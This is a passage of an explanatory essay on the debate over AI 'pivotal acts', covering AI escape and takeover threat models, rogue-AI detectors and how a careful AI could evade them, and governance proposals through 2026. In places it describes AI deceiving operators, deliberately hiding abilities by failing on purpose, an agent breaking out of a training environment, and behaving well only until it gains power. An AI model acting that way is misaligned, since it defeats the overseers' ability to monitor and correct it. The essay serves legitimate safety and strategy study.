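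A team may also be unable to stay unprepared. Another reader remarked that a team that reasoned well would foresee the situation long before it had the AI. If the team knows that the norm would then require it to act, it already has something close to a plan.

Others wanted more preparation. One reader thought AGI organisations should consider pivotal acts early and base much of their strategy on them, because otherwise they would be giving up on every future in which the first AGIs are extremely powerful. The reader compared this to mutual assured destruction, an extreme strategy that people developed because nuclear weapons were so different from earlier ones. The reader argued that new strategies of this kind need open analysis and talks between the major players.

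Rob Bensinger similarly objected to making pivotal acts taboo. If there is even a 10% chance that humanity will need one, he argued, it makes no sense to stigmatise the subject to do slightly better in the other 90% of cases. The researcher he was arguing with put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at more like 2% to 5%, and thought the stigma on LessWrong worked the other way, with readers dismissing gentler proposals as too optimistic.

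Bensinger's argument is about discussion, and most of Critch's is about organisations, so both could be right. People can study what a pivotal act would involve without joining a company that intends to perform one. The two are harder to separate when the people studying pivotal acts also work at AI companies or advise them.

### Who should be able to switch everything off?

Critch didn't think the world should go without any means of stopping a dangerous AI. He separated two ideas, A for "Alright" and B for "Bad":

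- **Idea A:** Humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulses that don't require a nuclear explosion. People could use them if an AGI had escaped onto the internet, or if an irresponsible country was developing one unsafely.
- **Idea B:** The teams developing AGI should be the ones who plan to build these capabilities.

Critch supported Idea A because disabling hardware does far less damage than explosives or mass brainwashing. He suspected that the same reasoning led well-meaning people to Idea B. But an AGI that destroys other people's property, or even recommends how to do it, adds a new danger, because it might be deceiving its operators. A weapon that people build and control without an AGI doesn't have this problem.

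Yudkowsky thought Idea A was obviously impossible in real life. He told Critch to do it, and promised to change how he spoke about pivotal acts if it worked. He also suggested starting with an easier problem, a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Critch admitted that he might bet on Yudkowsky's side if he were looking from outside the universe, but he did not think giving up on mainstream institutions was productive.

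One commenter uses a thought experiment to test how far a company can rely on those institutions. The first AGI is aligned and waiting for instructions, and it warns its makers that another project is one day behind and has got alignment wrong. No regulator could be persuaded and ready to act within a day. The case seems to favour Idea B, but it's also an argument for setting up Idea A in advance, so that someone outside the company can respond at once. If nobody has done so, the company has to choose between acting alone and doing nothing.

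A company could also pursue Idea A and keep Idea B in reserve. One reader thought this would be reasonable but could easily turn into Idea B. The company would have to decide when to give up on governments, and it might do so quickly. Persuasion can also range from ordinary lobbying to an AGI that secretly runs the government. To get governments' attention, the company might have to demonstrate something so threatening that it started an arms race.

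Another commenter proposed that developers sign a contract in advance. They would agree to stop their projects if the first successful team, or its AI, asked them to, and in return that team would treat them well. Force would then be necessary only against the few who refused to sign. The contract addresses the racing problem because developers would have a promise of good treatment before anyone knew who would lose. The proposal doesn't include a way for signatories to check that the winner's AI is aligned, or to make the winner keep the promise.

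### How would governments see it?

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano pointed out that other people have no reason to rely on a company's intention to use its power only to restrict powerful computers. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power for one actor to impose its will on all others. That power would also let the company dictate a new world order. Existing states would therefore see the plan as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thought they would be right.

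Christiano also thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world covertly, how strongly governments would respond, and how "toxic" this kind of plan is. A government could respond just because it doubts that a company's restraint will last, even if it doesn't believe the company is malicious.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on a similar idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state comes close to superintelligence, its rivals can expect domination by that state or an AI that nobody controls. Both outcomes threaten their survival, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical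 attacks on data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, and believed it already described the position of the leading AI powers.

If the theory is right, a pivotal act that relies on force is much harder than its supporters assume, because the project has to survive sabotage by its rivals before it can act against them. Good motives would not protect it, since the rivals are responding to what it will be able to do. The theory also partly resembles Idea A, because states would have the means to disable dangerous AI projects and the companies building AI would not control their use.

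Deterrence works only if states can see what their rivals are doing. A government can find large data centres in satellite pictures, but the pictures don't show how close the AI inside is to a decisive advantage. If the government waits too long, its threat is worthless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over a project that was never going to succeed. A company that expected sabotage would also have a strong reason to keep its progress secret, which would make its rivals more suspicious.

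In 2022 Critch was relieved that successful AI companies, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to endorse pivotal acts. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 includes a related rule that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A model that followed this rule would presumably refuse if Anthropic ordered it to destroy rival companies' hardware. But the rule depends on what counts as illegitimate, and it applies only to Claude, so it leaves open how Anthropic would use a large lead.

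### Whose values would the future have?

Nate Soares says that some people will probably have to perform a pivotal act, and he often hears the objection that a small group shouldn't have so much control over the future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (October 2022), he agreed that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. Since there wasn't one, he thought the job of preventing a catastrophe fell to whoever was in a position to do it.

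Soares also agreed that this group must not directly decide how the future goes. He thought it should end the acute risk period and then let a process that leaves room for moral progress decide what to do with the universe. He thought it would have been tragic for the Romans (Yudkowsky's example was the ancient Greeks) to fix their morals in place for all time, and that it would be just as tragic for any modern society to do so.

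He was fairly confident that a group that got this far would do the right thing. It would no longer be rushed and could study its options for as long as it needed. It would also have to be unusually competent and sane to have solved alignment, and he expected such people to see why they shouldn't lock in their current opinions. The serious alignment researchers he knew of were already trying to avoid this.

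The argument about character is the weakest part of Soares's case. His evidence is about researchers who have never had the power to carry out a pivotal act, and the people who control a successful project may not be its alignment researchers. A project can also get ahead because it is ruthless or well funded. Critch's worries about whom such a project would attract also count against the argument.

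One LessWrong reader rejected the idea of leaving no fingerprints. The reader argued that no procedure for letting values develop is neutral, so whoever picks one relies on their own values. Different ways of working out what the same group of people would want after reflection can lead to different answers. The standards might even come from the online workers paid to label an AI's training data. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as the builders chose a good procedure and admitted choosing it.

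A defender of Soares replied that the present is already good on its own terms in the relevant sense, because the Romans weren't able to lock in their values. The defender expected people to agree, on reflection, about large questions such as whether slavery is wrong, and to settle smaller disagreements, such as whether they want more chocolate or vanilla ice cream, by living different lives. The critic was more concerned with the choice of procedure, which someone has to make before this reflection can start.

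Soares's promise could make racing less attractive. In the model, a rival that expects to be treated well after losing has a higher *u₂*, and so less reason to join the race. But the rival has to believe the promise and accept the procedure that the winner chooses. A foreign government can't confirm before the act that the promise will be kept or that the procedure will be acceptable, and afterwards it may be too weak to object.

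## Could governments and other institutions do the job together?

Critch thought humanity needed a change as large as the one a pivotal act would bring. In June 2022, two months after criticising plans to act alone, he suggested a different way to achieve it in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He called the change a pivotal outcome and used the term pivotal process for many institutions each bringing about part of it.

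Critch's example is an "AI immune system". It would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, far more secure, and would include a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters that can shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this system on everybody, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each did part of the work, such as designing the emitters or installing them in their own territory, that would be a pivotal process. Critch admitted that the idea needed a lot more detail, and asked readers to assume for the moment that the system would make the world safe.

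Critch thought this job was an exception to the usual rule that getting something done is harder through many actors than through one. A process involving many institutions can go piece by piece, so it never changes the whole world at once. It also doesn't keep people alarmed that one lab is about to remake the world, and no lab has to hire people willing to do that. He thought such a process was safer and more practical than a single institution's act, but he did not predict that humanity would succeed.

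### Who would run the immune system?

Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked Critch to describe the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he couldn't tell whether Critch's plan was less frightening until Critch made it more specific.

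Another reader thought the dispute was about the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose without seeming extreme. On this reading, Critch believed that a process could reach a pivotal outcome while staying inside the window, and Yudkowsky denied that the immune system did so. The reader suspected that neither could name a strategy that did.

Countries inspect their own airlines to shared standards without a world government, and they could inspect their own data centres in the same way. Yudkowsky's questions therefore don't prove that only a dictatorship could run the system. The main difficulty is a country that refuses, because an AI built there endangers everyone else. Critch offers no solution to this in his post, and a process is most likely to need force when a country refuses.

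The emitters raise the same problem. A commenter who builds hardware and software systems for a living thought that a non-nuclear pulse would still need an explosive charge, so the plan amounted to firing missiles at computers. If the suspected AI were in China or Russia, the system would have to attack a nuclear power, which should have agreed to this beforehand. False alarms would therefore matter a great deal. If the system checked ten million servers once a day and wrongly flagged a harmless one only once in a million checks, it would still raise ten false alarms a day.

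The same commenter was much less worried about hackers. Yudkowsky had asked whether the new internet would withstand attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads one part of a memory chip so rapidly that bits in a neighbouring part flip. The commenter replied that the attacker has to know the exact hardware and software and run their own code on the machine for minutes to days. The commenter knew of no attack outside the laboratory that had used Rowhammer in the eight years since researchers discovered it.

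The commenter then sketched a monitoring system that would be hard to subvert. A group of computers inspects internet traffic. Each can report to a central supervisor only through a small separate device, which sends encrypted alerts in a fixed format. The supervisor has no connection to the wider internet. Every inspecting computer also sends it a signal 100 times a second, so it can detect a crash at once. A person reviews each alert before anyone acts on it. An attacker who took over an inspecting computer could send a false alert or fail to send a true one, but could not reach the supervisor.

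Another participant pointed out that nobody knows how to detect rogue AI. A crude detector will either constantly shut down harmless computers or miss a careful AI. A precise one could go without updates only if its designers got it right before seeing the newest AIs. If they keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates. The first commenter largely agreed that hacking was not the main problem, since a rogue AI doesn't need to hack a detector that often misses it. The commenter was also not convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any definite behaviour.

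Many institutions could build a more secure internet without conflict, and it is the part of the immune system that engineers understand best. The part that would stop a rogue AI still needs a way to recognise one and permission to strike across borders.

### Should anyone rule out the act?

Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process and said that people should choose one if it turned out to be the option most likely to succeed. But he didn't want them to consider only processes. Each extra step and participant adds a way for a plan to fail and makes its flaws harder to see, and he feared that design by committee would ruin promising projects.

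How much this matters depends on whether a process needs all its participants. Suppose six countries each have an independent 80% chance of doing their part. If all six are necessary, the process has a 26% chance of succeeding. If any four are enough, it has a 90% chance. Better internet security is closer to the second case, since each secure network helps somewhat even if others are insecure. A ban on dangerous AI is closer to the first, since one country that keeps building it can defeat the ban.

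Bensinger also objected to Critch's use of "safer", because a rule can reduce the harm one institution causes while leaving people in more danger overall. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This reduced the risk of harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a norm against pivotal acts might make each AI company less dangerous and still leave the world unprotected.

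Bensinger was thinking of the acute risk period, which he expected to end in disaster within a few years unless somebody completed an act or a process first. He expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so he thought it would be suicidal to delay the careful ones with any unnecessary step. Before that period, he strongly favoured slowing the whole field down. His comparison with the tests therefore works best if governments start late. If they start years before AGI, a slow process may have time to finish.

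Bensinger estimated that, if the future is saved, there is roughly a 2% to 5% chance that a pivotal process saves it, which was about the chance his opponent gave to planned pivotal acts. He proposed a bargain in which each side would publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously while saying how unlikely it thought that option was.

### The gain-of-function test

Critch expected AI companies to win over outsiders by showing them surprising capabilities before anyone had an AGI. Wentworth and Yudkowsky doubted this because of gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadlier to study it.

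Wentworth pointed out that there were already plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research, and plenty of frightening demonstrations. In 2011, for instance, scientists in the Netherlands and the United States made bird flu viruses that could spread between ferrets through the air. The US government stopped funding some such work in 2014 and resumed in 2017, and there was never a worldwide ban. Wentworth asked what would make governments act together against dangerous AI if they had not done so here. He thought gain-of-function research should be much easier to ban, because people know what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the experiments, whereas the worst problems with AI are hard to notice and the economic incentive to continue is enormous.

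The comparison is an imperfect test because it's unclear how hard anyone had tried. One LessWrong commenter had heard people talk about getting gain-of-function research banned as practice for banning dangerous AI. As far as the commenter remembered, leading biosecurity specialists weren't focusing on a ban because they saw easier ways to make progress. The commenter wanted the two groups to discuss it properly.

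Another commenter argued that AI differs from laboratory viruses, which threaten individual people much more than they threaten governments. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states, like other agents, try to survive. If this is right, governments might respond to AI more quickly than they did to viruses, at least once officials see AI as a threat to their own power.

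About a year after his original comment, Wentworth wrote that he should probably lose "at least some Bayes points", the imaginary points that LessWrong readers deduct from themselves for bad predictions. The world still hadn't banned research on AI capabilities, and he didn't expect it to, but governments had moved slightly closer to stopping it. This is a small concession, because it concerns how seriously governments were taking AI, while Critch's argument depends on them acting.

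In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new oversight policy was ready. It also ended funding for such research in China and other countries of concern. The order falls well short of a ban, since it mainly restricts one government's money, and the earlier suspension lasted only three years. The order also came after a pandemic that killed millions and that many Americans blamed on a laboratory. Nobody could rely on a similar disaster to get AI regulated, because according to Yudkowsky the first real disaster may leave no survivors.

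### MIRI turns to governments

MIRI had long thought an international agreement too difficult to place much hope in. It had more hope for an aligned AI that would keep others from building dangerous ones. In January 2024 it announced a different strategy. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that MIRI's own 2017 research programme had largely failed, and that it now had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. The public had also responded to warnings about extinction more sensibly than MIRI expected.

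Bourgon gave several examples from 2023. In March, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon also took part in a US Senate forum on AI, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone how likely they thought doomsday was.

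MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI thought they should build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. This is close to Critch's Idea A, which Yudkowsky had called obviously impossible less than two years earlier. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save the world, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

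Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote. She expected that influencing decision-makers at AI companies and building a scientific consensus about the risks would achieve more than hoping for much regulation in the next one to three years.

In a later LessWrong discussion, Bensinger too wrote that he no longer considered AI-enabled pivotal acts the best way forward, and favoured international agreements banning dangerous technology. When the person he was talking to proposed turning to less consensual options only if cooperation failed, Bensinger asked how anyone would know that it had failed, since by then it would probably be too late to prepare anything else. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a pivotal act in reserve, because building the AI it requires would take years and might be what the agreement is meant to prevent.

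Yudkowsky and Soares put the case for a halt to a general audience in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggested limiting unmonitored computing power to about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. In November 2025 MIRI's governance researchers published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track the chips and check how they were used, so the members would not have to trust one another. The researchers admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

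The questions Yudkowsky had asked Critch to answer frankly apply to this plan too. Somebody has to monitor the computers, and somebody has to deal with countries that refuse. Yudkowsky had himself answered the second question frankly in *Time*, where he wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

By 2025, MIRI was recommending a halt, which Critch would call a pivotal process because no single institution could carry it out. But Critch hoped to make progress step by step, and a halt does little until nearly every country that could build a superintelligence has joined. MIRI also adopted the proposal mainly because it had lost faith in its earlier plan, so its support is weak evidence that governments can carry out a halt.

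### What happened in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, politicians and AI companies were proposing limits that would have seemed far-fetched when Critch wrote. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban would cover any AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, and any AI able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity, such as overthrowing the US government. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

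The first part of this definition describes what LessWrong writers would call AGI, and it might cover some existing systems, depending on how a court read "broad range". The second part would probably cover any AI that could destroy the world's GPUs against the will of governments. An American company could then break the law by building the AI needed for a pivotal act, whatever its intentions. The ban would apply only in the United States, though the bill would commit the country to seeking international agreements and using export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

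The bill had not become law by early December. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, Associated Press, 2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. President Trump was also resisting calls for more oversight, including from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. One of them, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) noted calls from both industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI. The outsiders Critch had hoped for had evidently started to take an interest.

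A halt of the kind MIRI wants would also require China to take part. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both governments keep to that rule, it doesn't limit how powerful an AI anyone may build.

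The companies offered more. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explained that AI companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could rise as safety methods improved. OpenAI wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. It had stopped work on its own strongest models in September, when one of its agents broke out of a training environment, and wrote that it had lost ground to competitors as a result. But Altman and Brockman didn't propose a first limit, a body to check that companies kept to it, or a penalty for breaking it.

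They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work on shared measures. He warned that perplexity would make a poor limit by itself. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to write code and solve science problems, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Companies could also game the measure, and a limit would encourage them to do more reinforcement learning.

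Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, so an advance that now takes a year would take almost two. Ivanov was not sure that the estimate applies to those models, especially if companies put all their effort into improvements the limit didn't restrict. On these figures, a perplexity limit would delay progress somewhat but would not end the acute risk period.

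Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests a partial answer to the question of who would check. It includes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify the company's safety practices and report incidents. But the plan is voluntary and doesn't oblige Anthropic's competitors to do the same.

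So far Thiergart's forecast looks better than MIRI's strategy. Nearly three years after her footnote, leading companies were debating how to limit themselves, while Congress had done little. Critch had also hoped that companies would be part of the process. But a company can drop voluntary limits if a rival gets ahead, which is the situation that makes people want a pivotal act.

The closest match to Critch's prediction came in December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They were also moving their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

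According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, issued a public warning about the flaws on 2 December. They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in its own notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Officials urged a faster move to the newer encryption.

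Much as Critch described, companies with a surprising new capability took it to an influential outsider before using or publishing it, and the outsider responded. The episode also supports the commenter who thought governments would react faster to a threat to themselves, since states depend on encryption to keep their secrets. The response resembles the less controversial half of the immune system, because many institutions will each have to make their own part of the internet more secure.

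But officials responded by trying to fix the encryption. Neither the warning nor the companies' statement limits the AI that found the weaknesses, or the next one. The demonstration could even add to the race, because a government that learns what such an AI can do to other countries' codes has a reason to want the best one for itself. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fact that American labs "are not the only research labs" as a reason to replace the old encryption quickly, but governments could also take it as a reason not to slow down.

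## Could gradual progress make a single act unnecessary?

The response to the encryption flaws fits a pattern that Paul Christiano described in 2022. AI systems found a danger and many institutions began to remove it, though no single institution's action was decisive. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argued that help like this could greatly reduce the risk from unaligned AI, so no particular act has to be pivotal. He thought the search for single acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do.

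Christiano doubted that anyone needed to aim for one enormous, recognisable change. Critch still wanted such a change, though he wanted many institutions to make it through a "pivotal process".

### Help along the way

Christiano thought aligned AIs could shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by convincingly demonstrating the risks of unaligned AI. He thought they could also use up the "free energy", meaning opportunities nobody has taken yet, that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. An AI that escaped into a world with no other advanced AIs might find millions of insecure computers and many profitable trades that nobody had noticed. It would find far fewer of both if companies already had AIs patching their software and trading for them.

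A rough calculation shows how partial measures could add up. Suppose the world faces a 5% chance of catastrophe every year for twenty years, which gives it a 36% chance of avoiding one. If many small improvements halve both the annual risk and the length of the period, that chance rises to 78%, even though no single improvement ends the danger. This result depends on the risk in each year being small. If the first unaligned AGI is almost certain to kill everyone, halving the number of dangerous years achieves very little.

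Christiano expected AIs to become useful for alignment well before they were catastrophically dangerous. At first they would help in small ways, by suggesting ideas, spotting flaws in them and proposing changes. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he thought, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He conceded that if humans can't solve alignment, AIs might not either. But he argued that AI would not improve itself to the point of danger without alignment research advancing too.

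Christiano expected the useful AIs to come first because developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things, which weeds out any AI that hides its abilities. He argued that before any AI can design nanomachines, another will have done something slightly less impressive. He therefore thought it very unlikely that an AI able to overpower humanity with nanotechnology would appear in a world like today's. By then, earlier AIs would have either killed people in more boring ways or transformed research and development.

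Vanessa Kosoy questioned this in a critical review of Christiano's post. She pointed out that developers might train an AI in a field with plenty of data and then use it in a field with very little. The AI could hide its ability and fail on purpose in the new field, because training had never tested it there.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was wrong to ask every alignment researcher which pivotal act their AI would perform. In a LessWrong discussion, he said he wanted AIs to run factories, write software, manage armed forces, and negotiate and enforce agreements between AI companies. He wanted "competitive" alignment, meaning that these AIs would do such work about as well as unaligned AIs could, so that people could hold their own against a smaller group that used unaligned AI freely. He thought somebody in 1800 who saw the year 2000 in a crystal ball would also struggle to give a short,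 concrete account of what everyone was doing, and that Yudkowsky would wrongly conclude that this person had no clear picture.

Competitive alignment is in one respect a harder goal than a pivotal act. Developers of a task-directed AGI can leave out abilities and accept a slow, clumsy system as long as it does its one job. Christiano's AIs have to be safe at nearly everything without losing much performance, or careful users will fall behind careless ones. Kosoy expected that any realistic solution might carry some penalty. She argued that the larger the penalty, the more people have to rely on governments to keep unaligned AI from coming first.

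### Layers instead of heroics

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wanted people to stop using the term "pivotal act", had a more general objection. He argued that people mostly don't make complex systems safe through heroic actions. In his example, engineers make a nuclear power plant safe by changing a large share of the things that could contribute to an accident, and by adding layers of defence so that a failure in one part doesn't spread. Kulveit granted that a SWAT team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and stopping the reactor safely. But he thought other measures provide most of the safety, and he expected the same with AI.

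Four independent safety layers that each stop 90% of failures let through only one failure in 10,000, while a single layer that stops 99% lets through one in 100. But a misaligned AI, unlike a reactor, might search for a weakness that all four layers share, and then they would protect people little better than one.

Kulveit preferred to ask which forces, such as profit, culture or a useful piece of mathematics, push the world in a good direction and how to strengthen them. He thought developers would probably want alignment more as AIs became more powerful, because aligned systems work better, though he didn't claim that this would be enough. Christiano was less hopeful because he expected companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they wouldn't have to solve it until too late. Another researcher thought Christiano was too pessimistic, since nobody can let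 an AI run a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That is true of failures that customers notice, but companies could still sell an AI that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise.

Kulveit also challenged defenders of the concept to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years. Rob Bensinger replied that the lack of a precedent was weak evidence, because AGI is a new kind of event with its own causes. He argued that people can't tell from a general rule about complex systems when they are facing an exception to it. "You just die if you over-rely on the heuristic," he wrote. He also thought vague plans feel hopeful because nobody working on them has to face unpleasant trade-offs.

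Kulveit thought Bensinger had conflated two claims. One is that no smooth path leads from the present to a good future, which Kulveit found highly implausible. The other is that smooth paths exist but people won't follow one without deliberate effort, which he found plausible. He also objected to how MIRI's researchers reason about such paths. They call an AI "strong" if it can perform a pivotal act and "weak" if it can't, then classify a safety tool as helping with weak AIs but not strong ones. He argued that after several steps like this, gradual improvement looks hopeless partly because the labels don't allow for it.

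This is a fair criticism of Yudkowsky's dilemma about weak AI, which allows for harmless AI and AI capable enough to be dangerous, but not for AI that people can manage with effort. Still, Kulveit didn't say which forces would be strong enough, or when, and Bensinger can reasonably ask for those details before relying on such forces.

### Why takeoff speed matters so much

Most of this dispute depends on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects a "slow" takeoff, in which each advance adds a little and several organisations put it to use before anyone builds on it. Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. He thinks some important advances will have little effect on the economy, and that one project may then leave all the others behind.

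If the leading project is six months ahead and AI capability, by some measure, doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. With the same lead, monthly doubling makes it 64 times as capable, and weekly doubling about 67 million times. When capability doubles yearly, many people have similar AIs and can defend themselves, copy improvements and correct mistakes, but when it doubles weekly, the outcome depends entirely on what one AI does.

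One LessWrong commenter traced Yudkowsky's whole position to the expectation that one AI can gain enormous power quickly. If it can, somebody has to prevent any unaligned AGI from doing so. A safe AI then matters only if it can help with that, and its designers should be able to say how. Aligned AIs that are competitive in many fields would make no difference if a single unaligned one could quickly overtake them all. Another commenter pointed out that in a slow takeoff, less powerful AIs would already have taken the easy opportunities, so even a project that wanted to perform a pivotal act would need competitive AI to do it.

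Even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. In 2022, Christiano thought the world would probably become unrecognisable within years, rather than decades, of feeling a large impact from AI, with a real chance that it would take only months. But he argued that calendar years are the wrong measure. If AIs work ten times faster than modern society, two calendar years contain twenty years' worth of thought and action, some of which can go into safety and diplomacy.

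That helps with research more than with politics. Voters and legislatures don't deliberate ten times faster just because AIs do, unless they hand their decisions over to the AIs. A law that takes a government two years to pass would take twenty years by Christiano's measure.

Bensinger did not think competitive alignment would be enough. Even if people could align AIs as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after the first AGI, he thought they would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die, because attacking is easier than defending. Christiano thought so much would happen before that point that people today hardly need to plan for it. He expected states to build defences against particular technologies and then to restrict access to those technologies. If narrow agreements proved impossible, he expected states to aim for broader ones and perhaps a strong world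 government. He too thought the world might eventually need very strong controls, but he thought they were more likely to come from political change or conflict between states than from an AI company taking over.

Gradual progress up to AGI doesn't guarantee gradual progress afterwards. A commenter on Kosoy's review expected steady improvement until AIs could do research by themselves, then a jump to superintelligence within months if nobody stopped it. Until AIs can do research by themselves, progress depends on hardware and investment, which change slowly. After that, AIs can get far more out of existing hardware because they think much faster than people. Such a jump would be bad for Christiano's plan, because people would have very little time with AIs that can do research but aren't yet much smarter than their operators.

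### Two curves

Kosoy made a similar point with a model that Christiano had used himself. Let *x* be the level of AI progress at time *t*, growing in proportion to its own square:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²

The solution is the hyperbola *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which rises smoothly but without limit as *t* approaches *T*. In reality something would stop it before then, but the curve shows that smooth growth can be explosive.

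Christiano thought AI would improve itself by doing research much as humans do. It would get better at this gradually, with no threshold at which it becomes "smart enough to improve itself". Kosoy suggested that there may be two curves of progress. One is for AI that helps with research in mundane ways, such as by writing tools. The other is for AI designed specifically to improve itself, and this curve starts lower but climbs faster. Actual progress would follow whichever curve is higher at the time.

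For example, if both curves follow d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the time left until the explosion at level *x* is 1/(*kx*). At *x* = 0.1, the mundane curve, with *k* = 1, has ten years left. If the steeper curve crosses it there with *k* = 5, only two years remain. Progress would suddenly be five times as fast at the crossing, but AI's abilities wouldn't jump, so someone who measured only how capable the best AI was would notice nothing unusual that day.

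Kosoy had theoretical reasons to think that AI could become good at self-improvement early compared with its other abilities. She also thought humans have several important algorithmic properties that AI lacked when she wrote, so she expected progress to come in spurts as researchers discovered them. She therefore thought AGI was further away than Christiano or Yudkowsky did, which was one reason she was more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

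She replaced "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which suits this mixed view. She shared some of Christiano's dislike of the older phrase, because it carries too many assumptions and tends to start unproductive political arguments. Her term leaves open whether one project builds the defence suddenly or many people build it gradually. But it still implies that somebody has to build aligned AI capable enough to hold off unaligned AI, which people can overlook when they talk about gradual progress.

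### Is a useful helper already dangerous?

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that any AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. In a related reply to Kosoy's review, he argued that people can't solve alignment by adjusting systems too weak to be dangerous and hoping that their good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He didn't expect a theory on paper to work either. He advised people to "back off and augment" human intelligence before going further.

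Yudkowsky's reply is a strong objection to having one AI solve alignment by itself, but a weaker one to Christiano's plan, in which AI helpers would each contribute a small part of the work and people would judge the results. Christiano thinks judging research is much easier than doing it. He also argued that developers would never have to leap from a weak system to a very powerful one, and could instead keep training and testing as intelligence gradually increased. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thought they could learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it.

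A sceptical reader doubted that any of this would help, because better coding assistants also speed up the development of misaligned AI. An AI half as capable as the one that ends the world might only make that one arrive sooner. Christiano replied that future AI could automate both his job and the jobs of the researchers who make AI more capable. He thought it would be enough for aligned AIs to speed up good things as much as dangerous ones, and that his position didn't require AI to be more useful for alignment than for everything else.

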